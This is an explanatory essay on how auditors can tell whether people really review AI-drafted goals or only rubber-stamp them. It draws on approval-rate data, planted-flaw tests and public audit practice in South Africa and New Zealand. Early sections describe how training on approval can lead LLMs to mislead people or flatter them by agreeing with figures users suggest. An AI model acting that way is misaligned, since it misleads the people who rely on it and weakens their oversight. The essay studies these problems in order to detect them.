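The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. If the repairs manager asks the assistant why the deadline is 14 days and gets five figures about resident satisfaction, looking up one of them in the city's own survey will be more useful than asking again. Otherwise, the manager may feel they have questioned the target thoroughly and become more confident in it without having any more evidence for it.

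### Training on approval

Such behavior may come partly from how developers train LLMs. They commonly show people several answers to the same prompt and ask which is best, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the LLM so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This can train the LLM to mislead people even if nobody intends it. If raters can't tell a sound target from one that only looks sound, they will reward both, and they will reward the second more if it is more pleasant to read.

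A common version of this training also penalizes the LLM for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In theory, the best balance between the two gives an answer y the probability

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where p₀ is its probability before this training, r is its predicted approval and β sets the strength of the penalty. Imagine an assistant that is equally likely to write two versions of the repairs target. One warns that nobody has checked how dangerous the late jobs are, and the other leaves the warning out. Raters approve the first 70% of the time and the second 85% of the time. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the second version by exp(0.15/0.05), or about 20, so the assistant will leave out the warning in roughly 95% of its drafts. The numbers are invented, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

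Developers can counter this by rewarding answers they can verify, such as a proof or a working program. Few targets can be verified this way, so human approval is likely to remain a larger part of the training signal for them than for proofs or programs. A vendor that trained its assistant on the drafts customers accepted would be rewarding acceptance directly.

Training on approval can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. A manager who mentions a number may get it back with better reasons and mistake this for independent support. Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef tested for this effect in CRA's *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026). They collected 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini while varying the price suggested in the prompt, when the suggestion appeared, and whether it supposedly came from an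 intern or a reputable consulting firm. A city could run a small version of this test by asking its assistant for the same target several times, mentioning a different number each time, and checking whether the recommendation changes with it.

Sycophancy and GPT-4's stubbornness with the consultants could both earn approval, though they look like opposites, because agreement pleases people who already have a view and a confident defense may satisfy people who don't. Randazzo and colleagues observed one finished model, so their study can't establish that training on approval caused its behavior.

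### Learning or being steered

People often discover what they want by looking at options. Suppose the assistant finds in last year's records that 40 of the late jobs were collapsed kerbs near schools. It proposes a short deadline for hazards and a longer one for everything else. The manager, who had always assumed that speed mattered most, drops the single deadline. The draft has changed the manager's priorities, and most residents would be glad of it. If approvers had to stick to their first ideas, they could not benefit from anything new the assistant found in the records.

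One way to tell this apart from steering is to check whether the reasons themselves changed the person's mind. In their first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues gave another group a plain list of the AI's arguments to read before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, although the arguments were the same. Any extra influence from seeing the arguments mid-sentence gave people no better reason to change their minds.

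Another test would be to give similar managers the same repair records, along with a draft that favored speed for some and safety for others. If both groups studied the records and arrived at similar targets, they would probably have learned something from them. If each group adopted the priority in its own draft, its approval would reflect the draft more than the city's needs. The people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment behaved more like the second case, but they were writing short posts and had no records to study. Nobody seems to have tried this test with managers or councils.

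If there is a single approver, an auditor can ask which fact changed the approver's mind and whether they would change it back if the fact were wrong. The manager who dropped the single deadline can point to the 40 kerbs, which someone can check. It helps if the manager wrote down some priorities before opening the draft. The fact should also come from the original source, because an AI summary can slant it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that chatbot summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases, and that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review.

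A new priority's persistence is a weak reason to trust it, because people can retain a bias as well as a lesson. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making some of the AI's mistakes when they sorted samples alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and became more biased after working with a biased AI. A better reason to trust the priority is that the approver still holds it after hearing a good argument for the alternative.

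More options don't guarantee a free choice either. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) tested whether an LLM could protect people from the decoy effect, in which adding a poor third option makes one of the other two look better. The decoy didn't have this effect on people without the LLM, but it had more influence on people who saw the LLM's output, and the team couldn't establish why. Giving a manager four weak targets alongside a decent one may not make the choice any freer.

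An organization's written priorities change more slowly than a manager's opinions, so an auditor can use them to detect a shift in those opinions that the manager hasn't noticed. This works only if the priorities and the drafted objective have separate origins. If the assistant that drafted the repairs target also drafted the city's strategic plan last spring, the two will probably agree, but their agreement won't be evidence that anyone in the city wanted either.

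## How can an auditor detect a rubber stamp?

To detect a rubber stamp, an auditor has to work out what the approver would have done with a worse draft. She can't learn this from the signature, because careful and careless approvers both sign. She can look at how often the approver rejects drafts, how long each review takes, and what the approver changes, asks and writes down. She can also give the approver flawed drafts and count how many the approver catches.

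The approval rate is usually the easiest of these figures to get. Its counterpart, the override rate, is the share of AI proposals that the approver rejects or substantially changes.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a share f of drafts is flawed. The approver catches a share c of the flawed drafts and wrongly rejects a share w of the sound ones. The approval rate is then

A = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w).

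If 5% of drafts are flawed and the approver wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones, an approver who catches 90% of flaws approves

0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.6% of drafts,

and one who catches 10% approves

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 97.6%.

The first approver is nine times as good at finding flaws, but their approval rate is only four points lower because just one draft in 20 is flawed. The effect on the city is much larger, since about 0.5% of the drafts that the careful approver signs are flawed, compared with 4.6% for the careless one.

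Most offices also adopt too few objectives for an auditor to notice a four-point gap in approval rates. With 20 drafts a year, the careful approver would approve all of them in about 27% of years, and the careless one in about 62%. A lower approval rate doesn't prove that the review is good either. An approver who catches only 10% of flaws but wrongly rejects 6.2% of sound drafts also approves 93.6% of all drafts.

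The rate becomes useful once the auditor knows how many drafts were flawed. The approver cannot have caught more flawed drafts than they rejected, so

c ≤ (1 − A) / f.

Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of the assistant's original drafts against the city's records and finds that 20% are flawed. If the approver rejected 3% of all drafts, they caught at most 15% of the flawed ones, even if every rejected draft was flawed. Rechecking drafts is slow, but without it the auditor can't tell a careless approver from one who receives good drafts.

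### Approval rates in practice

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers and could change the resulting profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry data showing that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

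Some counsellors probably did just obey the computer. But 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, and they also influenced the scores through the answers they entered. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so a counsellor might tick "too much competition" instead. Some made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, which offered almost no help, whatever the automated score. Those people had no right of appeal. The override rate did not count these decisions because the counsellors made them before the computer produced its final result.

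A manager can keep asking an AI assistant for targets until it proposes one they like. The manager would then approve every draft that reached the signing stage, even though they had rejected several earlier. An auditor should therefore count the drafts that the manager discarded in the chat.

Staff may leave a result unchanged without agreeing with it. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of job center staff said in an official evaluation that the system was useless in their everyday work. The government dropped the system in 2019, a year after the Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

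Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. The score affects how much protection she gets, and officers can change it. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave the score unchanged 95% of the time, a figure taken from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, according to the newspaper's investigation, reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either police behavior had hardly changed or officials were repeating an old number. The 95% figure also describes the older system, since the Interior Ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) refers to a 2025 protocol for its successor, VioGén-2.

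Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, also writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim. In Poland, about half the counsellors had changed a profile at some point, but they changed fewer than one profile in 100.

The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had scored 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. This finding is a serious reason to examine the scores, but it doesn't show how well officers reviewed them. An auditor would also need to know what each officer could have seen that the score left out, and how often officers raised a low score for a woman who then got protection and survived.

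An auditor may learn more from whether reviewers make fewer changes when they are busy than from how often they make changes overall. In findings from Eticas that the AI Incident Database reproduces, officers raised the score in 5% of cases, and less often when they felt overworked. Overwork doesn't make the scores more accurate, so the drop suggests that officers were checking less. Similarly, if a city's managers reject fewer drafts in the busiest month of the budget season, and the drafts are no better that month, the managers are probably checking less.

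The highest recent approval rates come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. Early in 2026, users accepted 93% of these requests, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic. Users may have grown careless, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

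Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click without reading. It may be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence. If 1% of requests were dangerous, users who refused all of those and mistakenly refused 2% of the safe ones would also approve about 97%.

Approval logs can also leave out decisions that people have stopped making. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let some commands run without asking for approval. A city that lets its software renew last year's targets automatically would likewise have no record of anyone deciding to renew them.

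Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. This is encouraging because a plan is closer to an objective than a single command is. People see fewer plans than commands, and a plan is presumably easier to have an opinion about. But users may reject a plan because they want more detail or have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans.

### Seconds per decision

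In two months of 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna refused to pay more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. Software had checked each treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

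Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a later statement, Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that the process uses simple code-matching software, not AI, pays the vast majority of the claims it reviews automatically, and applies only after treatment. It also said that refusals under the process made up less than 1% of its claims. None of these points contradicts the reported figure of 1.2 seconds.

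Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the time here is strong evidence that the doctors weren't reviewing individual claims. A defender could reply that they didn't need to, because Cigna had already decided which diagnoses justified each treatment. In that case, the auditor should look at how Cigna made the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage. Company officials estimated that Cigna would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs, and acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test, a decision that someone may have spent weeks on and that determined thousands of later ones.

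A manager may have worked on a draft target long before signing it, so a quick approval may not be a rubber stamp. An auditor would have more reason to worry if the manager approved 40 targets in an hour and could not name any earlier work on them.

A longer approval time is weak evidence of careful review, because the approver may have left the document open while doing something else. An average time can also hide skipped questions. In December 2014 the Polish interviews took 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some of them.

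### Edits and questions

The number of words an approver changed is easy to count with software, but it is a poor guide to how well they checked the draft. Changing "14 days" to "10 days" alters one character but may require another crew, while rewriting the whole introduction doesn't affect the crews' work. An auditor should look for changes to the measure, the number, the deadline, the groups covered and the exceptions, and then find out what prompted them, since a manager may change a deadline only because they prefer round numbers.

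An approver's questions are better evidence of real review if the answers could have changed the decision. "How many of last year's late repairs were dangerous?" tests the target, particularly if the manager asks the crew leader and waits for the answer, while "Can we make this sound more ambitious?" only addresses the wording. An approver who asked useful questions before the draft arrived may have none left, so the auditor also has to look at earlier work.

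*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), offers questions for organizations whose staff review automated decisions about individuals, including whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as underperforming for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. Even a conscientious reviewer couldn't make that correction if they saw only the algorithm's result. For the repairs target, the auditor could ask what the manager knew that the assistant didn't, and where the manager used it.

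The auditor can also ask the approver what would have made them refuse. A manager might answer, "I would have refused if we were already closing more than 90% on time." If the manager never looked up the current figure, they didn't check that condition. If an approver can't think of any reason they would have refused, the approval was probably a rubber stamp.

### Who has to give a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC that recommends immigration cases for action, including deportations and conditions of immigration bail. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that examined documents the department disclosed, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group argues that this pushes them towards accepting.

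The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject any they consider unsuitable. A department can sincerely encourage this and still give staff a form that makes rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it.

If an official handles 60 recommendations a day and each rejection takes five extra minutes, rejecting one in ten adds half an hour to the day. Polish counsellors also had to justify each change in writing, and they saw a warning that the software recorded all changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think this partly explains why the counsellors made so few changes. Neither case proves that the extra work stopped people from objecting, but in Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people missed more errors when they had to supply a correction with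 each rejection.

Asking officials why they rejected a recommendation can reveal where a tool goes wrong, and may discourage them from overriding it out of prejudice. However, people can find their judgement hard to put into words. AP gives the example of an interviewer who doubts a job applicant's leadership but has to weigh that impression against an algorithm's score of 9.

If an organization requires reasons only for rejections, the auditor also has no explanation for the approvals, which she most needs to examine. The organization could ask for a one-sentence reason for every decision or, if that is too much work, for every rejection and a random tenth of approvals. The sentence should give a fact that the approver checked. "Aligns with our strategic priorities" would fit any target, and an assistant can write it in a second.

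The auditor can test whether the form contributes to a low override rate. The organization could require reasons for both approvals and rejections in some randomly selected offices and keep the old form in the others. If the selected offices reject more proposals, the form was affecting decisions, though the auditor would still have to check whether the extra rejections were right.

### Testing review with planted flaws

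Most of these signals are indirect. A more direct test is to seed a flaw, which means putting a known error into a draft and checking whether the reviewer finds it. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that an organization has to test along with the rest of the workflow. It warns that a plausible final result can hide ineffective review.

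Anthropic ran a large test of this kind. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so adding them as a second check would have helped very little.

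Anthropic published the results in a post promoting that automated check. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when they could lose their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Some of the drop may come from testers who click through quickly and so reach 50 requests sooner. The drop still fits the concern in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), which calls for agencies to test whether staff still notice failures after long use of a system. A city could test its managers when the assistant is new and again a year later.

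A city would have far fewer cases than Anthropic. Suppose its auditor plants 20 flawed drafts and the managers catch six. The catch rate is 30%, but another 20 drafts would probably give a different result. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of flawed drafts and z is 1.96, the Wilson method gives the 95% interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Flawed drafts caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
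|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |

The auditor can be fairly confident that managers who caught six of 20 are worse than managers who caught 18, but not that they are worse than managers who caught ten. If they had caught 60 of 200, the interval would be narrower, at 24% to 37%, but few cities adopt enough objectives for that. The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent. If one tired manager reviews all 20 on a Friday afternoon, the result mostly reflects the conditions that afternoon.

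The test needs sound drafts as well as flawed ones, because a manager who rejects everything would catch all 20 flawed drafts. If the managers reject six of 20 flawed drafts and six of 20 sound ones, they can't tell the difference.

Planted flaws can also help the auditor estimate how many real ones the managers missed. Suppose the managers catch 30% of the planted flaws and also find three real ones. If real flaws are equally hard to find, there were about 3 / 0.3 = 10, and the managers missed about seven. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the total could be from six to about 20.

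### What counts as a flaw in a goal

The auditor should plant a flaw that the organization's own facts and adopted priorities show to be a flaw. People can reasonably disagree about a target in a way they can't about a dangerous command. If the auditor plants a 21-day deadline because she thinks 14 days is right, she is testing whether the managers share her preferences.

For the repairs office, the auditor could propose a target of closing 90% of requests on time when the office already closes 94%, or cite a resident survey that the city never ran. If the city's strategy puts safety first, she could write a target that rewards crews for leaving dangerous jobs until last. To test whether reviewers notice omissions, she could remove the limit on the longest wait from an otherwise sound draft.

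The mix of flaws in a test will affect how many of them reviewers catch. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught most mixed-up digits but fewer than a third of the errors that required understanding the rules. A test full of wrong dates would therefore make managers look better at reviewing goals than they are. It makes sense to report separate catch rates for wrong facts and for measures that miss the purpose.

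Before the test, two or three people who know the work should independently judge whether each planted draft needs changing. The auditor should use only the drafts that all of them think do. The auditor should also decide in advance what counts as a catch. A manager who rejects a draft over its font hasn't found the flaw, but one who approves it on condition that someone checks the current closure rate arguably has.

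### Safeguards

Planting a flaw deceives reviewers, and a city could adopt the bad target by mistake. Anthropic avoided the second problem in its test by changing only the text that testers saw, so approving the request never ran the command shown. It told the testers that it was evaluating them, but not which behavior it was measuring.

A city can follow much the same approach. Staff should know that the auditor sometimes plants flawed drafts, but not when. Someone outside the approval chain should keep a list of these drafts and have the power to withdraw each one before it takes effect. Afterwards, the auditor should tell the managers which drafts she planted and what was wrong with them. She should also avoid flaws that would make a crew leader spend two days investigating a problem that doesn't exist.

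Planting false clauses in papers for an elected council is much harder to defend, because members vote in public and residents and reporters rely on the same documents. The council could instead agree to a practice session with old drafts, though members would probably read more closely than they do late in a regular meeting.

Results from 20 drafts are too uncertain to justify disciplining anyone. If most managers miss the same flaw, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a lack of time or a form that omits current performance.

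### When reviewers know what the auditor counts

Goodhart's law applies to reviewers. If an organization rewards managers for a high override rate, they can reject a few harmless drafts each month. If it counts edits, they can move commas. If it requires reasons, they can paste the same sentence each time. The Home Office's decision not to set targets for rejections is therefore sensible, whatever the faults of its form.

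Targets for speed can do more direct harm. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many claims they had handled. Its dashboards also set four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica report that PNHP reposted. A colleague recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do a good job in that time. An auditor who finds a time limit and a high approval rate should examine the time limit before criticizing the reviewers.

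Managers can also learn to pass a test with planted flaws. If the auditor always plants an invented study, managers will look up every citation and may have less time to ask whether the number of closed requests is the right measure. If half the drafts in a test are flawed, managers will soon expect flaws and read more suspiciously than they would in a normal year. The auditor can reduce both problems by planting fewer flaws, spreading them over the year and varying their type.

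Some of this adaptation is welcome. If managers start checking the current closure rate because any draft might be a test, the city gets better targets. The only drawback is that the auditor can't accurately measure how carelessly managers read drafts before they adapted.

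## Who checks an organization's goals today?

Public auditors in some countries already check objectives routinely. In South Africa, they test each year whether public bodies' indicators and targets are clear and relevant. In New Zealand, they examine councils' ten-year plans before the councils adopt them. Both practices began before chatbots could draft targets. An auditor of machine-drafted objectives can borrow a good deal from these practices, but many of the checks come only after people have spent a year working towards the goal, and auditors seldom have to find out who wrote it.

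### South Africa's yearly audit

Section 20 of South Africa's Public Audit Act, reproduced with later amendments in acts.co.za's *Public Audit Act, 2004* (2004), requires every audit report to cover the financial statements, compliance with financial legislation, and the body's reported performance "against its predetermined objectives". The body sets these objectives beforehand, usually in a plan. If a city publishes a repairs target, the audit report must therefore cover its reported performance against that target as well as its finances.

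The Auditor-General of South Africa's *Directive* (February 2025) explains how auditors do this. They first decide whether to give an opinion (the strongest form of assurance), a more limited conclusion, or only findings, which list problems without giving assurance about the rest. Then they choose what to test, favoring work that the law requires, is central to the body's purpose, matters greatly to the public, or makes up at least 30% of its spending or revenue. An auditor who picked water and housing on these grounds might not test street repairs at all.

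The auditor checks the information she has selected against up to 22 criteria in five groups. For consistency, she compares the annual report with the plan to check that the body reported on the indicators and targets it had adopted and that any changes were approved. For measurability, each indicator needs a clear definition and a way to verify its figures, and each target must be specific, measurable and tied to a period. For relevance, indicators and targets must relate "logically and directly" to the body's mandate and help achieve its strategic goals, and the indicators together must cover its core functions. These three groups concern the information's usefulness. The fourth group concerns presentation and includes a requirement that municipalities show the previous year's results. The fifth concerns reliability and requires that the reported results happened and that the figures are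 accurate and complete.

The findings can be mundane. A department might promise to inspect 400 schools and then report "visits" instead of inspections, or a municipality might claim 2,000 new water connections but have records for only 1,300. Auditors publish such findings in the audit report if they are material, but currently give their overall opinion or conclusion on performance information in a separate report to management.

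The main weakness, for a goal audit, is that auditors find bad targets only after a year of work, because the body submits its performance report with its annual accounts. IRBA's *Guidance for Auditing in the Public Sector* (2012), written by South Africa's regulator of auditors with the Auditor-General, quotes an international declaration that audits should reveal problems early enough to be corrected. The best time to audit an objective would be before it is approved. The Auditor-General can also run a "real-time" audit alongside a project, but chooses when to do so and uses it mainly to prevent fraud, losses and failures of service.

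### The repairs target under the South African criteria

If the fictional city were in South Africa, an auditor might get the following results for "close 90% of repair requests within 14 days".

| Criteria | What she would probably catch | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The office reported closures within 21 days, or changed the deadline without approval | Nobody had a reason for 14 days in the first place |
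| Measurability | "Closed" has no definition, so jobs marked "referred to contractor" count | A well-defined measure of the wrong thing |
| Relevance | The city's strategy puts safety first, but no indicator covers dangerous faults | Speed outranks severity, and the city has no written priority either way |
| Presentation | The office closed 94% last year, so a 90% target allows it to get worse | The late jobs waited for months |
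| Reliability | Some closures never happened, or staff recorded one crack as six requests | Faults that nobody reported |

She would be at her strongest on reliability. Suppose 5% of the recorded closures never happened. If she picks n closures at random and visits the streets, her chance of finding at least one false closure is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 95% for 60 visits. But however many closures she checks, none of them will be a broken streetlight that no resident reported.

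The office that closed all 900 of its routine requests and none of its 100 serious ones could pass most of this audit. It promised and reported 90%, and its records would support the figure. A hurried auditor would also find the target relevant, because repairing streets is plainly the city's job. Her best ground for objecting is the criterion that indicators must cover the city's core functions. She could argue that a plan with nothing about dangerous faults leaves out an important part of street repair. The city might respond by adding a separate road-safety indicator, which would satisfy the criterion while the crews kept working to the 14-day target.

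Machine drafting also makes some of these tests less informative. The LLM-written goals that Chi and colleagues tested did very well on a checklist much like the measurability criteria. A precise, dated target from a planning officer was at least weak evidence that the officer had thought about it, but an AI assistant can produce one in seconds for a city it has no information about. Auditors should still catch vague targets, because they cause trouble, but precision is now weaker evidence of the work behind a target.

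### Measures that mean something

In New Zealand, auditors must consider whether public bodies' performance measures are suitable. *Service Performance Reporting in New Zealand* (Heffernan, 2025), a set of slides for a British advisory board, summarizes the rules. Since 2022, an accounting standard has required public bodies to report an "appropriate and meaningful" mix of measures or descriptions. Under an auditing standard in force since 2024, auditors assess whether they did. Among other things, auditors consider whether the information covers the body's core purpose, whether readers could use it to judge the service, and whether it fairly reflects the auditors' own understanding of how the body performed.

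The last of these could matter for the repairs office. An auditor who has read the complaints and talked to the crews knows that the serious jobs waited. The reported 90% would be accurate, but it would not fairly reflect what she knows. The South African criteria give her no equally direct way to say that a correct figure is misleading. The drawback of the New Zealand test is that it relies more on the auditor's judgement, so two auditors might understand the same office differently.

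Many measures written by people have failed this kind of examination. In *Do your measures measure up?*, New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General reviewed six areas of the 2023 budget, worth over $101 billion a year. The Ministry of Education measured its oversight of the whole education system partly by how promptly it answered parliamentary questions and how many people visited or downloaded its new research reports. The ministry also had about $16 million to support parents and communities, but its measure covered only parents in one ten-week program. The two measures for a $465 million fund for administering benefits covered how quickly and accurately staff assessed claims, but not whether payments arrived reliably.

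The ministry has obvious reasons to choose such measures. It controls how fast it answers questions, already has the figures, and will rarely be embarrassed by them. The office wanted measures of what the spending achieved, and praised two others in the same budget: the rate of a common food-borne illness and the share of assessed fish stocks with no sustainability problems.

This review came earlier than a year-end audit. The office advised parliamentary committees as they examined the spending plans, when Parliament could still ask for changes. It examined the measures, and sometimes their targets, without challenging the decision to spend money on schools or benefits. For instance, it pointed out that the budget had no clear targets for different groups' access to mental health services, but left ministers to decide what those targets should be.

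Organizations can also change their measures too often, even when the new ones are better. Heffernan cites research in which 30% of measures were new or changed within one year, and half within two. Some of those changes presumably fixed bad measures, but a reader cannot tell whether a service is improving if its measure keeps changing. A busy official might also hand the work of replacing dozens of indicators every year to an AI assistant.

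### Auditing a plan before it takes effect

New Zealand's audit of councils' long-term plans comes closest to a goal audit at the right time. Every three years, each council produces a plan covering at least ten years that describes its services, the outcomes it wants, the costs and who will pay. Normally the Auditor-General's staff audit the plan twice, first as a consultation document for the public and then as a final plan before the council adopts it.

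The Office of the Auditor-General's *Our audits of councils’ 2024-34 long-term plans* (2025) reports on 58 plans. Auditors accepted 44 of them, though they drew readers' attention to uncertainties in 28 of those. They formally objected to the other 14, about a quarter of the total. Twelve received a qualified opinion, meaning that auditors objected to part of the plan, and two received an adverse opinion, meaning that the plan's underlying information and assumptions were unreasonable. Councils had often corrected other errors before auditors issued their opinions.

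Palmerston North received one of the adverse opinions. Its council assumed that it could pay for an upgraded wastewater system entirely through a particular funding law, and for new roads, a library and a museum through grants, partnerships and developers. At the time of the audit, it had not applied under the law or secured the other money. The auditors found too little evidence that someone would pay for the library, but did not comment on whether the city needed a better one.

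That question suits machine drafts well. If an assistant proposes closing 90% of requests within 14 days, that target depends on assumptions about crews, equipment and the number of potholes. An auditor who asked for the evidence before approval would quickly find out whether the figure came from the city's records, came from another city's plan or had no source. She wouldn't need to know that a machine had written the target, and she could ask the same question of a planner who had guessed.

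The plan audit used to examine performance measures more closely. The Office of the Auditor-General's *The introduction of long-term plans and changes to their content* describes the original mandate, which required auditors of the plans that began in 2006 and 2009 to report whether the measures provided a suitable framework for judging the services people actually received. Since reforms between 2010 and 2014, the mandate has covered whether the plan serves its legal purpose and whether its information and assumptions are good enough. Auditors no longer have to report on the measures separately, but they may still raise a poor one, because one purpose of a plan is to hold the council to account.

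A council can go ahead with a plan despite a critical audit opinion. Palmerston North had also received an adverse opinion on its 2021 plan, over the same wastewater system. Te Awamutu News' *Council, Audit NZ at odds* (2025) reports that Waipā's council put its draft plan to the public despite a highly critical opinion. The council wanted to transfer its water services to a new company owned jointly with other councils, but its balance sheet, about 40% of which was water, showed it keeping them. In a similar dispute, another council gave legal advice and transparency as its reasons and still planned to adopt its plan the same day, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Audit opinion ‘absurd’*. In both cases the auditors objected that the plan did not match the council's own preferred policy, and they took no position on who should run the water services.

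Councils complain about the expense. Gisborne District Council and 12 others asked for lighter audits in papers prepared for the annual meeting of LGNZ, the association of New Zealand councils (LGNZ, 2026). They wanted less repeated review of the same assumptions, more transparent fees, and effort in proportion to a council's size and risks. They have a reasonable case about duplication, but if only one of the two audits were kept, the choice would matter. An audit of the consultation document comes while residents can still influence the plan, whereas an audit of the final plan covers whatever the council changed after hearing from them.

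Parliament has since amended the law on councils, apparently without removing the plan audits. The New Zealand Government's *Bill passed to get councils back to basics* (2026) announced in September that the bill had passed its third reading. The bill drops councils' duty to promote four kinds of "well-being", directs them towards core services such as roads and water, and introduces six-monthly reporting. The version in New Zealand Parliament's *Local Government (System Improvements) Amendment Bill* (2025) changes the section on auditing annual reports, but its main clauses do not change the section on auditing plans. The New Zealand Government's *More improvements to strengthen Local Govt Act* (2026), which describes late amendments, mentions no change to plan audits.

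The 2025 version of the bill also says that a central government official "may" set standard measures for councils, where the existing law says "must". The official first has to consider whether a measure captures the level of service for a major part of the activity and whether it matters widely to the community. Any drafter could sensibly ask the same questions. National rules from 2013 required councils to report how often they responded to road and footpath requests within their own deadline, which is very close to the repairs target. But the same rules also required figures on serious crashes and the condition of the roads, so a council could not report only on how quickly it responded.

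Other countries may adopt similar checks. Fiji Sun's *Councils may face stricter auditing under proposed reforms* describes a proposal for auditors to examine municipal councils' strategic plans before the councils adopt them. The official who presented the proposal to the public came from a New Zealand city council.

### Why public auditors leave policy alone

New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General says that plan auditors "must not comment on the merits of any policy content". The select committee that proposed the audits in 2002 wanted residents to be able to trust the information in a plan when they took part in decisions about it, but it didn't want auditors to make those decisions. South African law sets a similar limit on the Auditor-General's optional services, which must not lead directly to the formulation of policy or deal with matters that the Auditor-General may later have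 to audit.

Auditors have good democratic reasons not to tell a council what its goals should be. Residents can vote out a council that they think cares too much about fast repairs, but not an auditor. An auditor who told a council to put safety first would have to judge the results of her own advice the following year. Councillors from every party also have to trust her figures, and they would stop trusting them if she seemed to favor one party's program.

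In practice, it is hard to judge a measure without also judging the goal behind it. When New Zealand's Auditor-General objected to judging education oversight by website visits, the objection was about a measure, but it also implied a view of what oversight is for. A South African auditor who finds that a city's indicators neglect a core function has to decide which functions are core. Both can defend their judgments by citing something the institution or the legislature had already adopted, such as a mandate or a strategy.

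The limit assumes that the people who adopted a policy also chose it, and machine drafting weakens that assumption. Auditors defer to a council because it was elected to make such choices. If the assistant chose the 14-day deadline and nobody on the council considered how long residents should wait, the council made no choice for auditors to defer to. An auditor who kept silent would be protecting the assistant's suggestion from scrutiny.

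She could respect the limit and still ask whether anyone made the choice. For example, she might report that the council adopted a single deadline for all repairs, and that she found no sign that anyone considered a shorter one for dangerous faults. The council could read this and keep the single deadline, but it would then have chosen it deliberately.

A council might reasonably object that an auditor could abuse such a question by demanding more evidence of deliberation for targets she dislikes. The risk is greater in a small city where everyone knows the auditor's politics. She could reduce it by asking the same question about a random sample of targets, including ones she thinks are excellent.

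### Federal goals in the United States

US federal agencies must write strategic plans under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress revised in 2010. They publish a new plan early in each presidential term, consult Congress while preparing it, and set performance goals under it. Agency leaders review progress on their highest-priority goals at least every quarter. Those reviews mostly concern whether the agency will reach its goals, though a leader whose agency keeps missing a goal may start to ask whether it was the right one.

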